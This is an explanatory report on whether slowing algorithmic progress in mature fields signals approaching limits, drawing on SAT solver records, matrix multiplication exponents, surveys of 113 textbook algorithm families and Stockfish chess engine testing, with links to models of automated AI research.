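# Algorithmic Progress in Mature Computational Problems as Evidence about Approaching Limits

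## What it means for an algorithm to approach a limit

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation, by improving the method rather than the hardware. Computer scientists have pursued it for decades in problems such as playing chess, checking logical formulas, multiplying matrices, computing Fourier transforms and compressing text. In some of these fields, large early gains gave way to small ones. This may be because the algorithms are close to the best possible, or because researchers have exhausted one approach and not yet found the next.

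The answer matters for machine learning, where improvement has come partly from better methods and partly from larger computers. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records from older fields because, if intelligence becomes one more algorithmic problem, the history of other algorithmic problems is a natural place to look for its likely course. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI progress will eventually run into computational and physical limits, but treats the amount of progress possible before then as uncertain. Mature fields have longer records than machine learning, and for a few of them mathematicians can say where the limit lies.

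### Measuring progress on fixed hardware

Computers got faster throughout these histories, so if a program ran ten times faster in 2010 than its predecessor did in 2000, the whole gain may have come from the processor. Running both programs on the same machine removes this effect. Satisfiability (SAT) competitions use this approach to compare solvers, which are programs that decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The results give the time each solver took on each formula on fixed hardware. By Grace's count, the 2007 competition produced 78,507 such timings. Where nobody has rerun the old programs, Grace estimates algorithmic progress by taking the overall improvement and removing the approximate contribution of hardware.

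Time to solve a benchmark set is one of several measures of an algorithm's performance. Theorists compare the exponent of the running time, which doesn't depend on the machine. Chess programmers use Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other; a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 75%. Compression researchers choose a fixed file and compare its compressed size in bytes. They also have to limit time and memory, since otherwise a file may be smaller only because the program ran longer.

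Each measure of progress can mislead. According to Grace, who prefers assessments planned before the results are known, surveys that use SAT formulas chosen after the fact show much faster progress than competitions do. Competitions also have a weakness, because the organisers publish the formulas and developers can tune their solvers to them.

The choice of scale matters even more, because it can determine whether there is a slowdown at all. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 20 percent to 10, then to 5, then to 2.5. Accuracy rises by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, as if the field were running out of ideas, but the error rate halves each time. Grace points out that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. In chess, for example, each doubling of a program's speed adds, as a rough rule, a similar number of Elo points, so a steady climb in Elo corresponds to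 exponential growth in speed.

One solution is to measure each algorithmic improvement by how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* does this for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate the Elo gain from each new version. On this scale, a small Elo gain can count as a lot of progress if matching it without the new algorithm would have taken much more computing time.

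Even a perfect measurement on fixed hardware would not show what a field could have achieved without better hardware. Epoch AI points out that faster machines let researchers explore more complex algorithmic ideas, some of which save computation. The measurement separates algorithmic gains from hardware gains, but the two may still depend on each other.

### Running time and constant factors

Asymptotic running time is how an algorithm's number of steps grows with the size of its input, ignoring constant multipliers. These multipliers, called constant factors, often determine which program is faster in practice.

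Suppose two algorithms solve the same problem on an input of size n, one in n² steps and the other in 500n. At size 100, the n² algorithm needs 10,000 steps and the other needs 50,000, so the algorithm with the worse growth is faster. At size 500 they take the same number of steps. At size one million, the n² algorithm needs a trillion steps and the other needs 500 million, so the n² algorithm is 2,000 times slower. If a programmer rewrites the second algorithm to need only 50n steps, every user gets a tenfold speed-up, but a theorist who records only asymptotic running time sees no change.

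If the multiplier were 10³⁰ instead of 500, the second algorithm would still have the better asymptotic running time, but it would be faster only on inputs larger than 10³⁰, which no computer will ever hold. Computer scientists call such a method a galactic algorithm. A field can therefore make great theoretical progress while its software gets no faster, or the reverse. A limit on the exponent also does not determine how much further engineers can reduce the constant.

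### Four kinds of limit

Headroom is the gap between the best known algorithm's performance and the true limit. Saturation is the state in which little headroom remains, so further work brings almost no gain. How confidently one can diagnose saturation depends on the kind of limit being considered.

The firmest kind of limit is a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm in a stated model of computation can use fewer than a given number of steps. Sorting by comparison is a simple example. Three items can be in six orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and any comparison method must sometimes make a third. For n items, the same argument gives a minimum of roughly n log₂ n comparisons, and common sorting methods come close to it. The proof covers only sorting by comparison, so it doesn't apply to a program that sorts numbers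 by reading their digits.

Strong lower bounds are rare, so researchers often work with a conjectured limit instead. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced one in 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has three variables. If the hypothesis held, every algorithm for 3-SAT would need at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation in October 2026. The conjectured limit had stood for 27 years even though faster algorithms were possible.

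A conjecture can also lead researchers to expect improvements that are impossible. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ steps, and every method needs at least about n², since the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), while conceding that scientific and wishful thinking were hard to tell apart here. By late October 2026, OpenAI had an algorithm with exponent 9/4, which Shpilka (2026) describes in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In a preprint released on November 24, the company claims that 9/4 is the exact value and gives a partial machine-checked proof. If the proof holds, the conjecture of 2 is false, as Maier (2026) explains in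 *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

A method barrier is narrower than either of these. It is a proof that one technique cannot pass a certain point, though other techniques might. In matrix multiplication, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed in 2015 that the laser method, the technique behind a long run of records, could never bring the exponent below 2.3725 from its usual starting point. Broad generalisations of the method could not go below about 2.3078, according to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems. The algorithm that attains an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, beats both figures, so it had to use a technique that these barriers do not cover, and 2.3078 was not the limit of the problem itself.

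Finally, the measure itself can impose a floor or a ceiling. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, and a compressed file must keep enough bytes to restore the original. Two chess engines that play almost without error will draw nearly all their games, so the rating gap between them will shrink towards zero even if one needs a hundredth of the computation. Such saturation may reveal little about the efficiency of the underlying algorithms. The test may have become too easy, and a harder set of problems, or the same games with far less time per move, might show progress continuing as before.

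### Two readings of a slowdown

If sound measurements show that gains have shrunk, the reason may be that little room for improvement remains. But gains can also shrink because the current method is exhausted or because researchers have stopped working on it, and in those cases the algorithm may still be far from its limit.

Over a short record, an algorithm nearing its limit can look identical to one that has only run out of easy improvements. Researchers tend to find these early, however far away the limit is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from machine learning: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. As Tadepalli puts it, each idea can only be found once. A developer who has done both must look for something harder, whether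 the best possible training method is twice as efficient as today's or a million times as efficient.

Each explanation for a slowdown implies a different response to change. If little room for improvement remains, a new technique should bring as little progress as the old one did, and so should a surge of funding or talented newcomers. If the current method is exhausted, a different method should produce a jump. If effort has dwindled, progress should pick up when people return to the problem. A lower bound close to the best known algorithm establishes that little room remains, at least for the quantity the bound covers. Without such a bound, a long period of little progress is weak evidence of a limit, because people may not have been trying very hard.

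That last possibility is hard to rule out. Grace found that inputs were generally harder to measure than outputs. Even when a chess program has a single author, outsiders rarely know how many hours the author spent on it, or how many of the ideas came from the wider community of chess programmers. Most of the historical data therefore measure how much algorithms improved but not how much work that took.

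### Research effort and the returns parameter

Economists who study innovation use the returns parameter, r, to measure how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling the effort doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

Under this definition, a field's progress can slow even when it is not approaching a limit. If a team of constant size works on a problem where r is exactly 1, its cumulative effort doubles between the end of the first year and the end of the second, then doubles again by the end of the fourth year, the eighth and the sixteenth. Efficiency doubles on the same schedule. The annual gain falls from 100 percent in the second year to under 7 percent in the sixteenth, although efficiency in this model can rise without end. To keep the percentage gains steady, the team would have to keep growing.

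In most fields that growth has to come from hiring, but once software does the research on software, efficiency gains can supply it. A fixed stock of computers can then run more automated researchers, who make further improvements. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on r. For simplicity, the following examples assume that machines do all the research and never duplicate work. If r is one half, each doubling of efficiency requires four times as much new work as the last, but the workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If r is 2, each doubling requires only about 1.4 times as much new work, so with twice the workforce it takes roughly 70 percent as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

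Epoch AI calls the accelerating case "foom" and the fading case "fizzle", names it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Estimates of r for various kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, and an r above 1 might not be enough for acceleration. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software may not reduce that need by much. In Tadepalli's model, which leaves out experiments, AI must also take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, or those tasks limit overall progress.

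Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because no amount of research can push software past what computation and physics allow. But an r below 1 does not imply that a limit is near. If r stays at one half, every hundredfold increase in cumulative effort brings another tenfold gain in efficiency. A low r therefore shows that further progress takes a lot of effort, which is compatible with plenty of room for improvement. An r that keeps falling as effort accumulates suggests a nearby limit more strongly, but a method that is nearly exhausted would produce the same pattern until somebody found a better one.

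## Surveys of progress across many algorithms

Accounts of algorithmic progress tend to come from fields where progress was fast. In 2010 a US presidential council of science advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had, in many areas, vastly exceeded gains from faster processors, but its evidence came from linear optimisation programs alone. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, pointed out that nobody knew whether those programs were typical. They traced 113 textbook problems through the research literature, whereas Grace had compared performance records from six domains. The two measures differ so much that one can show a large advance where the other shows none.

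### Six domains

Grace studied satisfiability, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace chose areas where improvement is easy to measure and described the result as a collection of first glances. In the online discussion after the report was announced, one reader guessed that the search had started "under the streetlight", where data were easiest to obtain.

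The unit of progress varied with the domain. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Go programs gained about one stone a year, a stone being the unit of handicap in Go. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year. Satisfiability solvers took roughly 10 percent less time each year. Some solvers for mixed integer programming, a form of optimisation in which certain quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware.

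Grace's main estimate is that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Speed-ups multiply, so this comparison makes most sense on a logarithmic scale. If hardware made a program 1,000 times faster, an equal contribution from algorithms would make it another 1,000 times faster, and a contribution half as large would make it another 32 times faster or so. The chess evidence was noisy but consistent with an even split between hardware and algorithms.

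The range is rough. For factoring, Grace could not separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms, because the computing time behind each record had grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990. In simulations of spin systems, which are simple models of magnetism, hardware improved performance by three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, and better methods improved it by another seven. That estimate comes from a 2004 report in favour of large-scale simulation, and Grace warned that the report's examples were probably chosen because they showed progress.

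Over spans of several years, progress in chess, Go and factoring was fairly smooth. Gains varied from year to year but were rarely zero. Chess departed from this pattern in 2008, when a new version of the engine Rybka brought a large jump in ratings. Ratings then stayed roughly flat until Grace's data ended. Progress on individual satisfiability problems was more erratic. After two years, the best solver might need almost as long as before, or a tiny fraction of the time.

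In machine learning, Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, which some researchers took as a sign of a limit. Roger Moore, who studied speech transcription, thought in 2012 that error rates on conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20 to 50 percent. Error rates have since fallen far below that range. Image recognition improved sharply while Grace was preparing the study. In late 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest that misclassified about 15 percent of the images, compared with about 25 percent for the other entries.

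### The histories of 113 textbook problems

Sherry and Thompson, both at MIT, picked 11 subfields from the syllabuses of 20 leading computer science programmes. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They listed the problems that the textbook authors had thought important enough to discuss, and excluded classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi by requiring at least one research paper on each problem. This left 113 algorithm families, each consisting of all the algorithms that solve one problem. They reconstructed the histories of these families from more than 1,137 papers.

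A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the family's worst-case asymptotic running time, which is how fast the number of steps grows with input size on the least favourable inputs. Few algorithms meet this standard. A family has eight algorithms on average, but only 1.44 improvements after the first.

The maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum, illustrates the rule. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed a brute-force method that takes about n³ steps, and soon afterwards one that takes n². Shamos then reduced this to n log n, and in 1982 Kadane found a method that takes about n. Later that year David Gries published another method with the same growth rate, which Sherry and Thompson don't count. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n cuts the number of steps a trillion-fold. Hardware improved about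 30,000-fold over three decades, according to a comparison by Lynch that the Computing Community Consortium reported. The growth rate cannot fall any further because every method has to read all n numbers.

By this count, progress peaked in the 1970s, when researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34 percent of those already known. Both rates then fell. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, describes a steady decline in the share of families improved, to 7 percent in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson could not tell why. Some algorithms may already have been optimal. Liu judged 64 percent of the families to be optimal, although a few of the lower bounds relied on a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and both forms were refuted in October 2026. The remaining ideas may also have become harder to find, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

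Just under half of the families show little or no improvement over their whole history, even on large inputs, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. Most of that rapid improvement came from replacing exponential methods with polynomial ones. For example, a programmer who knows how often users will look up each item can arrange the items in a search tree to make the average search as short as possible. Trying every arrangement takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes about n² steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes n log n steps when every item sits at the end of a branch. Nobody has since found an exact method whose running time grows more slowly.

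These histories look very different from Grace's smooth curves. Hardware improves steadily, but algorithms improve in steps that are "usually large but infrequent", according to *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon 2021), MIT's own account of the survey. Much of this difference is probably due to what each study measured. A chess engine or an optimisation solver contains hundreds of techniques, and its developers can improve a few every year, so overall performance rises gradually. Sherry and Thompson record only changes in the growth rate of the best method for one problem, and these happen once or twice in a family's history, if at all.

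Because the steps are so rare, an average yearly rate is weak evidence of whether a family is still improving. The trillion-fold gain on maximum subarray averages about 93 percent a year over the period from 1977 to 2019, but all of it came by 1982, and no further gain of that kind is possible.

### Why the measured gain depends on problem size

When a new algorithm has a better asymptotic running time, the speed-up grows with the size of the input. Suppose a programmer replaces a simple sorting method that takes n² steps with merge sort, which takes n log₂ n. The speed-up is the old number of steps divided by the new one, or n / log₂ n. The logarithm, log₂ n, is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. It is about 10 when n is a thousand, 20 when n is a million and 30 when n is a billion. So when the input grows a thousandfold, the top of the fraction also grows a thousandfold,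 while the bottom rises by only about 10.

| Input size | Steps at n² | Steps at n log₂ n | Speed-up | Average yearly gain over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 12% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 | 31% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million | 54% |

The last column gives the constant yearly rate that would produce each speed-up over 40 years, for comparison with hardware. In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of their survey, Sherry and Thompson put the improvement in hardware since 1978 at about 50,000-fold, or roughly 32 percent a year up to 2017. Replacing n² with n log n therefore gives a yearly rate well below that of hardware for a thousand items, almost equal to it for a million and well above it for a billion.

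Sherry and Thompson could calculate improvement rates for 110 of the 113 algorithm families in their survey, and they found faster progress on larger inputs. At an input size of 1,000, only 18 percent of the families improved faster than hardware, and the median family improved by 6 percent a year. These figures rose to 30 and 15 percent at one million, and to 43 and 28 percent at one billion. The median family improved faster than hardware only above an input size of about 1.06 trillion.

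Whether algorithms or hardware improved faster therefore depends on the size of the problem, and scale matters similarly in neural networks. Some of Grace's data fit this pattern. Among the handcrafted and industrial formulas that appeared in consecutive satisfiability competitions between 2007 and 2011, solving times fell by 9 percent a year for those that initially took under a second and by 24 percent a year for those that initially took more than 100 seconds.

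Growing problem sizes also make a slowdown harder to interpret. Switching to merge sort gave a hundredfold speed-up when computers could hold a thousand records. On a billion records, the same switch gives a 33 million-fold speed-up, although nobody has improved the growth rate since. Users can therefore gain more from old algorithms as their data grow, even in a field where research has stopped.

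### Gains that the surveys miss

Choosing problems from textbooks affects the results in at least two ways. Liu notes that textbook algorithms are likely to be very well studied, with more of the work on them already complete. A new problem may take years to reach a textbook, so the fall from 34 percent to 7 percent may exaggerate the slowdown in algorithm research as a whole. Textbook authors may also prefer problems with elegant solutions, which would raise the share of families that improved. Liu's list of families also omits satisfiability and the Fourier transform.

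How Sherry and Thompson group algorithms into families matters less. Their draft had 128 families, and the published version had 113. Between the two versions, the share that improved in the 1970s changed from 30 to 34 percent, and the shares that outpaced hardware at the three input sizes changed from 17, 30 and 45 percent to 18, 30 and 43 percent.

Ignoring constant factors could have been a more serious fault. If the new method in the table needed 20 times as many steps as the formula gives, its advantage on a thousand items would drop from a hundredfold to fivefold. Sherry and Thompson checked how often this happens by using the original papers to count steps, constants included, for the first and last algorithm in 65 percent of the families. Counting sort, for instance, has four loops that each run through the input, so they scored it as 4n steps. The gains were almost the same as before.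 But complicated algorithms are harder to count and more likely to have huge constants, so constants may well matter more in the remaining 35 percent. Fast matrix multiplication is the clearest case, since Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors.

Worst-case running time misses a lot of practical progress. The mixed integer programming solvers in Grace's study, for example, doubled in speed every year while their worst-case running time stayed exponential, which would count as no progress under Sherry and Thompson's rules. Sherry and Thompson also give a score of zero to any family that moves from one exponential method to another, because they consider both hopeless on large inputs. This is reasonable for an input of size one billion, but for an input of size 40, going from 2²ⁿ steps to 2ⁿ reduces the work from about a trillion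 trillion steps, which is out of reach for an ordinary computer, to about a trillion, which it can finish in minutes. Some of the families with "no improvement" may therefore have improved a lot on small problems.

The survey also leaves out memory. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, extended the collection to 118 families and found that nearly 80 percent had seen no asymptotic reduction in the working memory they need. Where memory use fell, it fell faster than the access speed of memory chips rose, which was about 3 percent a year after 2000. Programs often spend much of their time waiting for data, so a method that needs less memory can run faster even if it takes the same number of steps.

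The largest omissions are parallel and approximate algorithms. Tontici (2024) reports in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. A parallel method need not reduce the total work, so only part of this is algorithmic progress on unchanged hardware. Approximation often reduces the total work. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest tour through a set of stops. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, whereas a method that takes about n³ steps for n stops can guarantee a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

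Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, looked for approximation methods across the same 118 problems. Approximation had significantly improved only about a fifth of the problems, but it has improved roughly 8 to 12 percent of them in each decade since the 1970s. By the 2010s, this share was at least as large as the share of families in which exact methods improved. Part of the decline after the 1970s may therefore reflect a change in researchers' goals. Sherry and Thompson note that researchers could also have turned to approximation because exact methods had stopped improving.

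Finally, the survey's data end in 2019. One later advance was in finding shortest paths from a single starting point in a network where some links have negative lengths, a textbook problem that is not on Liu's list. For a network with n nodes and m links, the best sequential method took about m√n steps from 1993 until 2022, when Bernstein, Nanongkai and Wulff-Nilsen reduced this to about m, according to *A Simple Parallel Algorithm with Near-Linear Work for Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2024). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, as the survey would, this is a thousandfold gain on a network of a million nodes. The exponent for matrix multiplication, which is on the list, fell from about 2.37 to 9/4 in 2026. For a matrix with a million entries, which has 1,000 rows, the same scoring method gives a gain of 1,000^0.12, or a factor of about 2.3.

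## Chess engines on fixed hardware

A chessboard has a fixed size, so the growth rates that Sherry and Thompson counted can't be used to measure progress in chess. Progress instead means that a program plays better in a fixed time on a fixed machine. Much of the record since Grace's chess data ended comes from Stockfish, whose volunteer developers test proposed changes over many thousands of games.

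### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. At the end of each line it gives the position a number, called the evaluation, which estimates which side is better. It then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the highest number and Black the lowest, a method called minimax. The engine searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out.

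If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, a complete search eight half-moves deep reaches about 656 billion positions. A refinement called alpha-beta search avoids much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level. If the first reply it examines to another move wins the engine's queen, it can reject that move without examining any more replies.

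Pruning also drops moves that merely look bad, which risks discarding good ones. Reductions search doubtful moves less deeply, and extensions search important ones, such as checks, more deeply. The Stockfish team estimates that at a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per turn. That comes to roughly 640 million positions, far fewer than in a complete search to depth eight. Because its search is so selective, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would find.

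Newer versions of Stockfish prune more. According to *Useful data*, a page of measurements on the Stockfish wiki, Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49 from the starting position. This ratio exaggerates the gain in strength, because a version that skips more moves benefits less from each extra level of depth.

### The change of 2020

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions using chess concepts that experts had written by hand and tuned through testing. The developers then added a small neural network, a type that programmers had first used in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a first test of 60,000 games in which the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo.

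The network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", runs on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine can reuse most of the previous calculation. When testers switched off this shortcut in a 2023 version, its speed fell from about 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million, and its rating fell by about 68 Elo. Even with the shortcut, that version was slower than the last one with handcrafted evaluation, which reached 2.3 million on the same model of processor. It still played better, because its more accurate evaluation of each position more than made up for the lost speed.

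*Useful data* also reports a tournament between Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016, and its successors up to version 15. Each player had five seconds plus a twentieth of a second per move. The first four upgrades gained 96, 47, 57 and 32 Elo. Stockfish 12, the first release with a neural network, gained 174, and the next three gained 71, 77 and 74. The shrinking gains before Stockfish 12 mainly reflected the limits of handcrafted evaluation, but an observer in January 2020, when Stockfish 11 came out, could reasonably have concluded that chess programming as a whole was nearing its limits.

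At slower speeds the jump was smaller but still large. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put it at about 130 Elo. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, guessed in the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to match Stockfish 12.

### The record up to Stockfish 19

Testers usually play each opening twice, with the engines swapping colours, and an engine wins the pair if it scores more than its opponent over the two games. The table combines the developers' announcements with ratings by Pohl (2026), who runs the versions on identical machines. Each engine gets one processor thread and 30 minutes, plus five seconds a move. Release dates come from Computer Chess Index (2026) for versions up to 18 and from NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) for version 19.

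| Version | Release | Announced Elo lead over previous major version | Pairs won for each pair lost | Pohl's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | April 2022 | 36 | 9 | – |
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | up to 12 | 3811 |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 | 3846 |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 4 | 3875 |
| 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 | more than 3 | 3905 |

Pohl's ratings rose by about 30 points a year between versions 16 and 17, about 20 between 17 and 18, and about 50 between 18 and 19. These rates are rough because each rating has a margin of error of up to nine points. The pair ratios fell after version 16, although the announcements may not all describe the same test conditions. Together, these measures suggest a real slowdown from 2023 to early 2026 and then a recovery. The two latest releases each introduced a new network design. Stockfish 18 gave the network information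 about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added features describing pairs of pawns.

Other ratings suggest a much sharper slowdown. Computer Chess Index rates engines at three time controls. At the middle one, Stockfish gained 316 points between February 2018 and April 2022, but only 22 between then and January 2026. At the longest, the gains over the same two periods were 202 and 66. The announcements are also puzzling, because version 15 won nine pairs for each one it lost and led by 36 Elo, while version 19 won little more than three for each loss but led by up to 44.

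### Why rating leads shrink

If an engine scores a fraction s of the points, with a draw counting as half a point, its Elo lead is 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)). An engine that wins 10 percent of its games and draws the rest scores 0.55 and leads by about 35 Elo. If the weaker engine improves until it loses only 2 percent of the games and draws the rest, the stronger one scores 0.51 and leads by about 7. The stronger engine has still never lost a game, but games against any opponent cannot show how much stronger it might be, because even a perfect player could only draw against correct play.

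Top engines now draw most games that start from balanced positions. The Stockfish team says that engines of similar strength draw nearly 100 percent of such games at slower speeds. The share is lower on public rating lists, where the opponents are weaker. In April 2025, Stockfish 17.1 had drawn 74 percent of its games on the CCRL list, against opponents rated about 80 points lower on average. In *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls*, the forum user Modern Times (2025) concluded from figures like these that testing from balanced openings had become pointless.

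Stockfish's developers had already changed the starting positions for their tests in August 2021, when they switched to openings from human games that leave White with a clear advantage. Pohl (2021), who announced the change in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected draws in these tests to fall from around 90 percent to around 50 percent. Each engine plays both sides, so neither benefits overall. White plays to win and Black to draw, and a small difference in skill often decides which succeeds.

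The advantage must not be too large. The forum thread *Drawkiller Openings Project* (2018) gives the extreme example of a game that begins 1 f3 e5 2 g4, which lets Black checkmate at once. Each engine would win with Black, so every pair of games would end level. Pohl advises testers to choose a smaller advantage if draws fall below 45 percent.

Draws have since gradually become more common even from unbalanced openings. Of Pohl's 27,000 half-hour games, 63.4 percent were draws, and Black won only 40. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) also selects its openings to limit draws, and aims to keep the overall draw rate under 80 percent in two of its lower leagues.

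Developers also adopted a different scale, normalized Elo. It subtracts one half from an engine's average score per game, divides by the standard deviation of a single game's result, and multiplies by about 347 to give numbers of a familiar size. For the engine that wins 10 percent of its games and draws the rest, normalized Elo is 0.05 / 0.15 × 347, or about 116. With 2 percent wins, it is 0.01 / 0.07 × 347, or about 50. Normalized Elo therefore roughly halves as draws rise from 90 to 98 percent, while ordinary Elo falls by four-fifths.

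Normalized Elo is mainly used to plan tests. Testers need more games to distinguish a smaller normalized lead from luck, about five times as many at 50 as at 116. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that when developers set their thresholds in normalized Elo, the expected length of a test no longer depends on the draw rate or the choice of openings. Ordinary and normalized Elo can differ widely for the same match. In one from late 2025, which a user posted in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025), a development version led Stockfish 17 by 42 ordinary Elo and 103 normalized Elo.

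### The chess or the measure

Matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 help separate real diminishing returns from the effect of draws. *Useful data* reports results at two speeds, with ten seconds or one minute per player plus a small increment for each move. From balanced openings, Stockfish 17 led by 108 Elo in the ten-second games and by 72 in the one-minute games. On its own, this looks as if better software matters less once both engines have time to find good moves.

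The testers then gave Stockfish 14 extra time to see how much it needed to match the newer engine. In the fast games it needed about six times as much. In the slower games it was still behind with eight times as much, and extrapolating the trend suggests it would need about 16 times as much. The newer engine therefore saved more computation at the longer time control, even though its Elo lead was smaller there. In the one-minute games from balanced openings, the newer engine won 13,475 game pairs and lost 131.

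Stockfish 17 came out 38 months after Stockfish 14. A sixfold saving over that period is a gain of about 76 percent a year, and a 16-fold saving is about 140 percent. Sherry and Thompson's figure for hardware was roughly 32 percent a year. Epoch AI has estimated r from Stockfish's test data to address the separate question of how much research effort this took.

The same matches show how much Stockfish 14 gained from extra time. The table gives the average gain per doubling over the first three doublings. Game-pair Elo, the scale that *Useful data* recommends, is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, with a pair counting double if one engine won both games. It leaves out level pairs.

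| Scale and openings | Starting from 10 seconds | Starting from 1 minute | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced | 41 | 21 | −48% |
| Elo, unbalanced | 61 | 39 | −36% |
| Game-pair Elo, balanced | 64 | 52 | −19% |
| Game-pair Elo, unbalanced | 67 | 57 | −15% |

By the usual measure, the value of a doubling halves when games become six times longer. On the scale that leaves out level pairs, it falls by less than a fifth. Most of the apparent decline therefore comes from draws, and the rest may be real diminishing returns. Forum testers had suspected this earlier. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Laskos quotes Adam Hair, who doubled the number of positions that the engine Gaviota examined and found that the gains shrank much less when draws were left out.

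Game-pair Elo also has a flaw, since it cannot show that decisive results are becoming rare. It would give the same lead to an engine that won ten pairs and lost one out of 20 as to an engine that did so out of 20,000. Decisive results have become rare from the normal starting position, so a newer engine adds almost nothing for somebody who only wants a good result from there. The progress is still easy to notice when analysing games. The Stockfish team says that upgrading from version 14 to version 17 lets a user analyse at least six times faster at about the same quality.

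These comparisons fix the hardware that plays the games but not the hardware that trains the network. Stockfish 14 learned from billions of positions, and version 19 from hundreds of billions, with evaluations by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that runs on graphics processors. Some of the gain in playing efficiency comes from this increase in computation before the games.

### How far engines are from perfect play

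Nobody has solved chess, so the evidence about how much engines can still improve is indirect. The most common approach is to measure how an engine's strength changes with more computing power. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which covers more than 110,000 games, each doubling adds less Elo than the last, until the curve is almost flat. Rising draw rates would flatten the curve even if play kept improving, so its shape is weak evidence of how many mistakes remain.

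Endgame tablebases allow a more direct test, but only of the last phase of the game. They list the correct result of every position with few enough pieces, so an engine that consults them never misjudges such a position. In ten-second games, six-piece tablebases added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11, 7 to Stockfish 14 and less than 3 to Stockfish 15. Engines seem to have little room left to improve in this phase, at least in ways that affect results.

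For the rest of the game, counting uneven pairs from the same opening gives a minimum number of mistakes. Every position has one correct result, so two perfect players would always split the pair, and an uneven pair means at least one engine made a mistake. In the match from late 2025, which gave each engine a minute and eight processor threads, 956 of the 2,451 pairs (39 percent) were uneven. In Pohl's half-hour games, Stockfish 19 scored about 54 percent against Stockfish 18, which implies that at least one pair in six was uneven. The true number may be higher, because a pair also ends level if both engines make the same mistake.

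Testers chose most of these openings because they lie close to the border between a win and a draw, where a small mistake can change the result. From balanced openings, 92 percent of game pairs were tied when Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time as Stockfish 17. Engines still have plenty of room to improve in difficult positions, but in games that start normally, their mistakes seldom change the result.

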